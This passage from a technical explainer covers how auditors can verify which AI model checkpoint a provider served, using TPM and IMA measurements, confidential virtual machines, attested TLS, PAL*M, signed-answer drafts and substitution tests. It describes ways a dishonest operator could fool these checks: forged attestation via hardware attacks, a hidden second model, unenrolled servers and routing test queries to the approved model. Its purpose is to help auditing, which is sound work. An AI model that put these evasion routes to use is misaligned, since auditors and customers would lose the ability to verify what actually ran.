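| Google Cloud, SEV-SNP | Virtual TPM, apparently outside the guest | Google ran the TPM and kept the firmware closed |
| Google Cloud, TDX | Intel's runtime registers | Google's closed firmware recorded the first measurements |

The closed source code is a problem because a digest identifies a program without showing what it does. A customer could confirm that Azure's guest had the firmware Microsoft expected, but not that the TPM this firmware ran was trustworthy. Amazon's virtual firmware was open source, so customers could build it themselves and get the same digest, but that digest didn't cover the operating system.

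Some of this has changed. Rezabek and colleagues describe Azure's software as closed before OpenHCL, Microsoft's open-source replacement. A company should check its provider's current offering, especially where the virtual TPM runs.

These products make an audit trail harder to falsify, even if the customer still has to trust the provider. To falsify server 417's record on Azure, the provider would have had to build a TPM that gives false reports into its product or find a flaw in the processor's protection. With an ordinary guest, one administrator could have done it by editing memory. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that the products are, strictly speaking, superfluous if the customer still has to trust the provider, but that is too harsh for an audit trail.

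### What still has to be honest

Even with open-source code throughout the guest, the record depends on four parties or components.

**The processor maker**, AMD or Intel, designs the chip, protects the keys at the top of the certificate chain and certifies the keys that sign reports. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

A flaw in the chip maker's firmware can undo the protection. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in April 2026 that let a malicious host without physical access read and change a guest's memory and forge SEV-SNP reports. The researchers confirmed the flaw on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and AMD released firmware updates for those and two earlier generations.

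Encryption protects the guest from the host, but a compromised guest kernel can still leave out B's entries, and the processor will sign the resulting register value. *The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reduces this dependence on the guest kernel by running small, separately measured programs at level 0, where the kernel can't change them. This slowed most processor- and memory-heavy work by less than 2%, and work with many reads and writes by up to 15.68%. A program that computes checkpoint digests could run at level 0. The kernel would still fetch the files, but it couldn't falsify the digest of the bytes it delivered.

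Azure offers a verifier, a service that checks a guest's evidence and returns a signed result. Relying on that result means trusting Microsoft's closed code again, unless the company using the service also archives the original evidence for an auditor to check.

#### Flaws that come to light later

A flaw discovered later can also cast doubt on old records. Suppose the example took place in 2026. The company's reports from 12 March would have seemed sound at the time, but the ETH Zurich researchers published their findings a month later. In September, the auditor has to judge those reports using what people have learned since March. AMD's reports include the firmware versions, which helps the auditor find servers that hadn't yet received the fix.

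The firmware version in a report doesn't help if someone has extracted the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys. Asad and colleagues describe researchers who did this on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using only software. With that secret, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including patched ones.

This is another reason to put a digest of each day's records in a transparency log. If the log shows that a report existed on 12 March, a forger who obtained the key in June can't have made it. The log doesn't help against someone who already had the key in March.

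### When the owner is the adversary

Confidential virtual machines protect a customer's guest from the host. An outside auditor may instead need to guard against deception by the company that runs the guest. If that company also owns the hardware, it controls both the guest and the host.

The owner could build a kernel that records every file except those of B. Measured boot or the launch measurement would identify that kernel correctly, and the owner's verifier would accept it because the owner had put its digest on the approved list. The auditor therefore needs their own approved list. They can examine the kernel's source code, its settings and the IMA policy, build the system image themselves, and check that its digest matches the one in the server's reports. This works only if building the same source always produces the same bytes.

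An approved kernel is not enough if the owner can log in as root and load a module or add false entries to the record. The safest image gives nobody root access while it runs, including the company's own staff. Staff would have to build a new image for each repair and have the auditor approve it. This is a considerable burden, but it gives the owner much the same access to the running system as an outsider.

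The owner also enrols the machines and could register a false attestation key. An auditor who doesn't trust the owner should run the registrar and the verifier themselves, or at least choose the random numbers and check the certificates. But neither approach reveals a server that the owner never enrolled, which could be running B.

### Which chip signed

Like a TPM's endorsement key, a processor's signing key can identify one particular chip. An AMD processor signs reports with a key derived from secrets built into the chip and from its firmware version, and AMD's certificate identifies the chip. Rezabek and colleagues describe a similar identifier for Intel processors, which every TDX guest on the machine can read.

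Chip identities let an auditor count machines. Without them, the owner could keep one honest server running A and forward every request from the auditor to it. That server could start many guests, each with its own virtual TPM and keys, and answer for all 1,000 servers. If the reports include chip identities, the auditor will see the same one repeatedly.

AMD also lets cloud providers sign with another kind of key, called a VLEK, whose certificates don't identify the chip. Providers may prefer it because they don't want customers to recognise individual machines. Asad and colleagues call the two keys equivalent except for that identification. They are equivalent for a customer who only needs to know that the processor is genuine, but an auditor counting servers needs to tell the chips apart. Amazon's guests used VLEKs in the 2025 comparison, while Azure's and Google's used keys tied to the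 chip.

### Which machine, and where

A genuine chip identity doesn't show where the chip is. The auditor could visit the data centre, record the identity of each processor and TPM, and compare later reports with that inventory. The company would have to report every repair that replaced a processor or TPM, and a chip could still move between visits.

When an auditor or user connects over a network, the machine that supplies the evidence may not be the one at the other end of the connection. The usual defence is for the guest to put a hash of its connection key in the report's 64 bytes. Asad and colleagues conclude that a matching hash shows the connection ends inside the attested guest, but later research suggests that this is too optimistic. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar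 of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection. None of them prevented attacks in which a client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The problem affected products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

Rezabek and colleagues try to prove that a guest is in a particular provider's data centre. Their system combines two signatures, one from Intel for the guest and one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. An attacker could try to run the guest on a machine at home and forward the TPM requests to an honest server in the data centre. To prevent this, the system links the two kinds of evidence:

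1. When the host starts, the processor measures its software, including its virtual TPM, into the physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's attestation key only if those measurements have the approved values.
3. The guest puts a hash of that key in its Intel quote.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, the hash, and whether the virtual TPM's registers agree with the guest's runtime registers.

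The researchers built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. It doesn't yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, because the comparison in the last step needs runtime registers.

The system relies on the data centre's operator being a neutral third party, with more to lose from a scandal than to gain from tampering with a customer's server. This is a reasonable assumption if the AI company rents its machines, because an independent provider can vouch for the hardware. Even an ordinary virtual TPM on the provider's host may then be stronger evidence of what the company ran than a physical chip in the company's own building. But if the AI company owns the data centre, the operator is the company being audited, so it is not neutral.

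### Physical access

Findings from 2025 and 2026 show that security depends heavily on who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of current server processors. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a description of it as cheap and simple. The attacker needs brief physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, and a dishonest owner has both.

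Rezabek and colleagues write that recent physical attacks have extracted the keys that sign attestation evidence for Intel's older SGX technology, and that the attacks also affect TDX. Someone with such a key can produce validly signed evidence falsely stating that a machine is running any software they choose. The forged evidence doesn't have to come from the machine it describes, or from any confidential virtual machine.

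In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another physical attack on current processors. The attack can forge the evidence for a TDX guest. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, its effect on AMD SEV-SNP is more limited, but no simple software update can fix the underlying weakness on either platform.

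Intel and AMD accept the findings but reply that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company has no plans for mitigations, for the same reason, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same response to a different attack. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

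AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a flaw that requires physical access. AMD released fixes even though it considered the flaw out of scope. AMD's newer firmware also checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and includes the result in attestation reports.

The makers' position makes sense for a cloud customer, who, as Asad and colleagues put it, distrusts the provider's software but trusts the provider not to attack its own hardware. An auditor can't make that distinction when the owner has the hardware. A confidential virtual machine in the owner's building therefore proves nothing if the owner is willing to tamper with it. It does make fraud harder than a plain log does, because someone has to work on the machine itself in secret instead of just editing a file.

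### What survives each adversary

The table shows what an auditor can still rely on in each case, provided that the IMA policy covers the model files and the archive has regular quotes. In the last row, the machines are in the owner's building, except in the fourth column, where an independent cloud provider runs the virtual TPM. "Entries" means evidence that the kernel recorded the listed files, not that the server used them to answer requests. None of the four set-ups reveals a server that the owner never enrolled.

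| Adversary | Plain log | IMA with a physical TPM | IMA with a host-run virtual TPM | IMA in a confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | Version names and times, if the program logged them correctly | Entries for the exact files opened | Entries for the exact files opened | Entries for the exact files opened |
| Intruder with root or kernel control | Only lines copied elsewhere before the break-in | Entries from before the kernel takeover | Entries from before the kernel takeover | Entries from before the kernel takeover |
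| Dishonest cloud host | Nothing | Entries, on a dedicated server whose firmware the customer has checked, unless the host tampers with the hardware | Nothing | Entries, if the TPM or runtime registers are inside the guest, unless the host tampers with the hardware or uses a firmware flaw |
| Dishonest owner | Nothing | Entries, if the auditor approved the whole system and nobody has root access, unless the owner tampers with the hardware | Entries, on the same conditions for the system, if the provider is honest | Entries, on the same conditions for the system, unless the owner tampers with the hardware or uses a firmware flaw |

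## Connecting the record to the answers users received

So far, the auditor has assumed that other records show that the disputed answer came from server 417. Without those records, even a perfect measurement list doesn't settle the customer's question. The company may have sent the request to a server that it never enrolled with Keylime. Or server 417 may have held a second, cheaper model in memory beside the approved one and used it for easy questions. If that model came from a measured file, its digest is in the list, but the list doesn't show which of the two models wrote a particular answer.

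### Seven links between question and answer

To tie one answer to one checkpoint, the auditor needs evidence for seven links:

| Link | Possible evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A digest of the exact text the customer sent | The company adds hidden instructions before the text reaches the model |
| Encrypted connection | A quote that contains a hash of the connection's key | The connection ends at a machine that passes requests on |
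| Server identity | The certificate of its TPM or processor | The company never enrolled the server |
| Serving code | The program's entry in the measurement list | An intruder changes the program in memory |
| Checkpoint | The digests of its files | A second model runs beside it |
| Accelerator | A signed report from the chip | The report doesn't identify the weights |
| Response | A signed digest of the answer | The program signs an answer from another model |

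The evidence for each link can be valid even when the pieces come from different machines. For example, a company could present a valid attestation quote from a server running the software it claims to use, along with a correctly signed answer from another server. Each record therefore has to include something from the record it links to, such as a hash of a key.

In many services, the customer's encrypted connection ends at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. The customer can then check at most the load balancer, and has to rely on it to choose a server whose software is in the record.

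### Tying a connection to a quote

Most web connections use an encryption protocol called TLS, in which the server proves that it holds the private key matching the public key in its certificate. An ordinary certificate links the public key to a web address, not to a particular machine, so the company can copy the private key to as many servers as it likes.

A server with a TPM can put a hash of the public key in its quote, much as a confidential virtual machine does in its report. The quote has one field for outside data, which normally holds the verifier's random number, but the server can fill it with a hash of the random number and the key together.

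PRA-TLS, which Sasaki and colleagues presented in October 2026, does something similar with a TPM, IMA and Intel's SGX technology. SGX protects one part of a program, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine. The team didn't design PRA-TLS for AI services. It proves that the right application is calling an enclave, and the machine under examination is the one that opens the connection. The exchange works like this:

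1. The verifier sends a random number while the two sides are setting up the TLS connection.
2. On the other machine, a small trusted program hashes the application's code. It asks the TPM for a quote of PCRs 0 to 11, with a hash of the random number and the application's digest in the outside-data field.
3. The application's enclave puts this quote in the connection's certificate, together with an SGX quote that contains a hash of the connection's public key.
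4. The verifier checks both quotes, compares the digests with its reference values, and accepts or refuses the connection.

An attacker might forward the request to an honest machine and return that machine's TPM quote. To prevent this, the trusted program has its own enclave, which encrypts the random number with a key derived from the processor. The application's enclave can derive the same key only if it is on the same machine.

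A model server could use most of this design, with some changes. PRA-TLS compares PCR 10 with a fixed value, which works only if the machine always loads the same files in the same order. On server 417, the verifier would have to replay the list instead. The server would also need to restrict which programs may use the TPM, because a TPM signs whatever outside data it receives. Without that restriction, root on an honest server could request a quote that contains another server's key. PRA-TLS uses SELinux to give only the trusted program access, and relies on the kernel to enforce this.

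The median time to set up a connection rose from 2.8 to 1,301 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for a connection that stays open all day, but not for a server that gets thousands of new customers an hour. A busy server could instead get one quote for its key every few minutes and show it to everyone who connects.

Sasaki and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to prove that their protocol resists replayed, forged and forwarded evidence. The proof assumes that the TLS connection is secure, so it doesn't cover the attacks on attested connections that Sardar's team found.

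An attested connection can convince the customer at the time, but it leaves little evidence for an auditor months later. Both sides of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the data, so either could have made up a saved conversation. The server also has to sign the answer so that an auditor can verify it later.

### Serving programs that report their own weights

BlindLlama, an open-source project from 2023, was an early attempt to give customers evidence about the model itself. According to BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, the server hashes its own code, the model weights and its TLS certificate, and stores the results in PCRs. It then gets a quote and sends it to each customer in a proof file. The customer's program checks the quote before sending any data. *Attested TLS*, also from BlindLlama, explains that the certificate has to be included because a malicious server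 could otherwise forward a genuine proof file from an honest one.

BlindLlama's first release offered the Llama 2 70B model without attestation, which the project's roadmap left for the next version. The developers also relied on a virtual TPM from the cloud provider, and Azure did not yet sign a certificate for the TPM's attestation key. BlindLlama's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* acknowledges that even with that certificate, customers would still have had to trust the provider's hypervisor.

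BlindLlama's quote covers the server and its weights but not individual answers. Laminator, a 2025 system, ties each answer to a checkpoint. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes how it runs a model inside an SGX enclave, hashes the query, the model and the response, and has the processor sign the three digests together. But SGX can't use a GPU (graphics processor), so Laminator is practical only for small models, such as image classifiers. Mathematical proofs could replace the trusted hardware, but Asokan says one such proof for a language model takes about 13 minutes.

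#### PAL\*M

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the idea to large language models. Their prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and has sole use of an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For a single question, it works as follows:

1. The requester sends the question and a random challenge.
2. The program in the virtual machine loads the model and hashes it, along with the tokenizer and the question.
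3. The GPU produces a signed report on its own state.
4. The model writes the answer, and the program hashes that too.
5. The program passes the digests and the challenge to the processor, which includes them in a signed quote.

In a conversation, the program also hashes the earlier messages, because they influence the answer. A customer who has saved the question and the answer can hash both and compare the results with the hashes in the quote. An auditor can look up the model's digest in the evaluator's report. If the company adds a system prompt, the quote should cover both the customer's text and the complete text that reached the model.

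The team measured the extra time on three small models, compared with the same virtual machine without PAL\*M:

| Model | One question, without and with PAL\*M | 50-question session, without and with PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (15 GB) | 14.5 s, 43.3 s | 227.0 s, 256.2 s |
| Gemma 3 4B (8 GB) | 22.1 s, 40.6 s | 471.2 s, 489.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini (7 GB) | 13.4 s, 29.9 s | 232.7 s, 249.4 s |

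The paper reports PAL\*M's overhead as a share of the total time, 46% to 66% for one question and 4% to 11% for a session. The slowdown looks larger when compared with the time taken without PAL\*M. Llama took almost three times as long to answer one question and 13% longer for a session.

Nearly all the extra time goes into hashing the model, which took 27 seconds for Llama's 15 GB. At that speed, hashing checkpoint A would take almost five minutes. A server would have to hash A once and reuse the digest for every answer, which is safe only if nothing can change the weights after the server hashes them.

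Some large models wouldn't fit in the prototype's GPU, which has 94 GB of memory. The team suggests converting them to a less precise number format, but that produces different files with different digests. PAL\*M can also attest the conversion, which lets an auditor link the smaller model to the one the evaluator tested. For Llama, attestation added 39 seconds to a 774-second conversion.

The scheme works only if the program that does the hashing is honest. A dishonest program could hash one model and answer with another, and the processor would still sign the result. The quote also identifies the software in the virtual machine, so an auditor can examine the code, as with the load and unload events. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, so PAL\*M does not protect against an owner who tampers with the hardware.

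### What a GPU attests

The most direct evidence for server 417 would be a signed digest of the weights from the GPU that holds them. Current GPU attestation doesn't provide this. In PAL\*M, the GPU's report covers the driver, firmware and other configuration, so the program has to hash the weights separately. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* likewise describes attestation of the GPU's confidential-computing state.

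The GPU still provides part of the evidence for the accelerator link. Before the model runs, the virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted channel, and the report shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode is at the other end. The hardware provides evidence only about the channel, so the auditor has to read the program to confirm that it hashed A, sent A through the channel and loaded nothing else. If it did, A is in the GPU.

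The processor's and GPU's reports identify the language model only if the application or container image contains the weights, or contains their digest and code that rejects weights that don't match it. Vendors sometimes promise more than this. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* tells customers that the two reports together verify the exact software, including the language model, but the items it lists are the bootloader, the operating system, the application or container image, the GPU's firmware and start-up status, and the program loaded on the GPU.

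### How self-reporting compares with IMA

| | IMA | Serving program that hashes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Other models on the same server | Recorded, if a rule covers their files | Not recorded, unless this program loads them |
| Weights downloaded straight into memory | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Link between weights and an answer | None | Yes, if the program also signs the answer's digest |
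| Software that has to be honest | The kernel and the firmware beneath it | The same, plus the serving program and its libraries |
| Work for the company | Writing a policy and keeping approved digests | Changing the program, and having someone review each new version |

Using both makes sense. IMA's list identifies the serving program, so the auditor knows which code to read, and it can also reveal a second model's files. The serving program records what the kernel can't. If the company can implement only one, IMA is much less work, but the company can't use it to answer the customer's question without reliable routing records.

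### Which services attest the model in 2026

Tinfoil, which runs openly published models in confidential virtual machines, is the clearest example of a service that attests its weights. Its tool, Modelwrap, applies dm-verity's block checks to model weights (Tinfoil, 2026). Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model, packs it into a read-only disk image and publishes the image's root hash. Tinfoil then puts that hash in the kernel's start-up options, so the launch measurement covers the weights even though they load later.

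The launch measurement therefore differs between A and B. Because the root hash is a start-up option, replacing A with B normally means starting a new virtual machine, so the return to A on 14 March would also be visible. Anyone can build the image for a public model and compare the root hash. If the weights are private, customers can confirm only that the model hasn't changed, but an evaluator with a copy of A could compute the root hash and put it in the report.

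The checks make loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but they add no overhead once the weights are in the GPU. Building the image took about four minutes for a 183 GB model. The serving program needs no changes, so this approach is more practical than PAL\*M for most companies, although it doesn't sign individual answers. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the server that routes requests is also attested, so customers don't have to take the routing on trust.

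Other services concentrate on the software around the model. In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests from its devices, to servers in Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish every binary (compiled program) for inspection, but the document doesn't mention digests of the model weights. Researchers can download and run the published software, but they run it with demonstration models, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

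According to Cohere's *Security Model*, its encrypted Model Vault runs in a confidential virtual machine with an attested GPU. This protects customers' questions from the cloud provider but doesn't by itself identify which checkpoint is running. For the first release of Private AI Compute in late 2025, Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned to add more attestation later. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, still describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify.

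This difference in emphasis is understandable because most of these systems exist to keep customers' data private, and privacy depends much more on what the software does with a question than on which weights produce the answer.

### Proposals for signed answers

If every answer had come with a signed receipt, the customer could have kept the evidence from 12 March without relying on the company's archive. Several common formats for such receipts have been proposed, but none has been adopted as a standard.

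*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from training data to answers. Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet and lets anyone submit a draft. It is one person's proposal, dated 31 March 2026, and it expired on 2 October. No later version seems to have appeared.

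Under this proposal, the company signs a deployment record that links a signing key to a digest of the weights and to evidence from the hardware. The server uses that key to sign each answer, together with the time, a sequence number, and digests of the question and the weights. This is close to what the customer needs, but the draft doesn't ensure that only a server running A can use A's key. A company that holds the key could sign an answer from B and attach A's digest. To prevent this, the key would have to stay inside measured code, as in PAL\*M.

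A long delay before an audit also makes an answer's signature harder to check. Sharif recommends replacing the answer-signing keys at least once a month and removing old public keys from the published list 30 days later. By late September, the key from 12 March would be gone from that list, and the auditor would have to get it from the company. The company should therefore put its public keys in a transparency log from the start.

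Another individual draft, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), binds the model's identity and digests of the input and output to evidence about the machine. A newer revision, current until January 2027, covers Intel TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves but not GPU attestation, so its receipts would not prove the accelerator link on server 417.

### Finding servers outside the record

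The best protection against an unrecorded server is a customer program that won't connect to one. For Private Cloud Compute, Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. A company could give its customers a program that accepts a connection only if the server's evidence is valid and includes A's digest. An unrecorded server could then receive requests only if someone defeated the attestation. This doesn't protect customers who use an ordinary website or their own software, as the customer in the example probably did.

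For those customers, the auditor has to look for servers that aren't enrolled. One way is to compare the enrolled machines with an independent inventory. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its system, mainly to detect tampering in the supply chain. With a similar ledger for the AI company, built from suppliers' invoices and visits to the data centre, an auditor might find 1,040 servers with GPUs when only 1,000 are enrolled. The other 40 may be for research, but the company would have to explain them. An inventory of the company's own buildings won't include servers that it rents elsewhere.

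Routing records can also reveal requests answered by servers that aren't enrolled. Suppose the company billed customers for 50 million requests on 12 March, but the logs of the enrolled servers add up to only 47 million. The other 3 million were answered somewhere else. The company writes both sets of records, but it can't easily understate the bills, because customers have copies. It could still inflate the servers' logs to hide the gap. Signed receipts would make this harder, because the auditor could ask a sample of customers for their receipts and look for each one in the logs.

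*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual draft from August, proposes a register in which a provider lists the servers authorised to answer in its name. The register would help customers spot an impostor, but it would be less useful against a dishonest provider, which could list a server that runs B.

### Test queries

An auditor can also send questions as an ordinary customer and study the answers. This requires no cooperation from the server operator, so it also works on servers that are missing from the record. Several groups published such tests in 2026, mostly to catch resellers that charge for an expensive model and deliver a cheap one.

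The main difficulty is that honest providers use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by running the claimed model on the auditor's own machine. For each answer, it calculates how improbable the text is under that model and compares this with what the model would typically write:

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise is the negative logarithm of each word fragment's probability, summed over the answer. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, until the z values are centred around zero. This removes shifts that affect all the answers, such as those from an unusual temperature. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. Too many suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

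The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older tests, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected no substitutions in the team's comparisons. One audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees.

The results are weaker when the substitute is the previous release of the same model at the same size, which is the case most like A and B. The detection rates in four set-ups were 33%, 42%, 69% and 0%. In the last set-up, the rate rose only to 7% even when a quarter of the requests went to the older model. A test that detects no substitution therefore doesn't rule out a switch between two similar checkpoints.

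Other tests don't need the model's weights. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a service to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With five such questions and 250 requests, costing under 5 cents, the test had high detection rates among 16 models when the substitute answered every request. *KBF* (2026) builds its fingerprint from the limits of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests.

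These tests compare behaviour rather than weights, so a change of settings can look like a change of model. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes caused some models to fail. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a provider's system prompt can cause text-based tests to raise false alarms about an honest provider. Its own test examines which tools a model calls, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints in the experiment. For the company in the example, an alarm might be caused by B or only by a new system prompt. The measurement list could help distinguish the two if it covers the settings file.

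A dishonest company can also try to recognise the test questions and send them to A. Fixed questions about colours are easier to spot than the ordinary conversations that *API-TAIL* uses. The auditor should vary the questions and send them from ordinary customer accounts.

It is hard to detect when a small share of requests goes to an unrecorded server by testing the answers. If 1% of requests, chosen at random, go to such a server, 200 test queries have an 87% chance of reaching it at least once. But one or two odd answers among 200 are too few for a statistical test to flag. A customer's program that requires a valid quote would catch the first request sent to that server.

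All of these tests need something reliable to compare with, which is a problem if A is the company's own unpublished model. The evaluator could solve this by recording A's answers to the test questions during the original evaluation. Miao and colleagues' method can reuse a stored fingerprint like this for later audits, as long as the settings stay the same.

Nobody can send a test query to the service as it was on 12 March, but *API-TAIL* needs only saved questions and answers. If the customer saved a few hundred questions with their answers from 10 to 14 March, and the company gives the auditor access to A, the auditor can score the answers in September. A high count of answers that are improbable under A would support the customer's suspicion that another model was in use. The disputed answer alone would be far too short to settle the matter.
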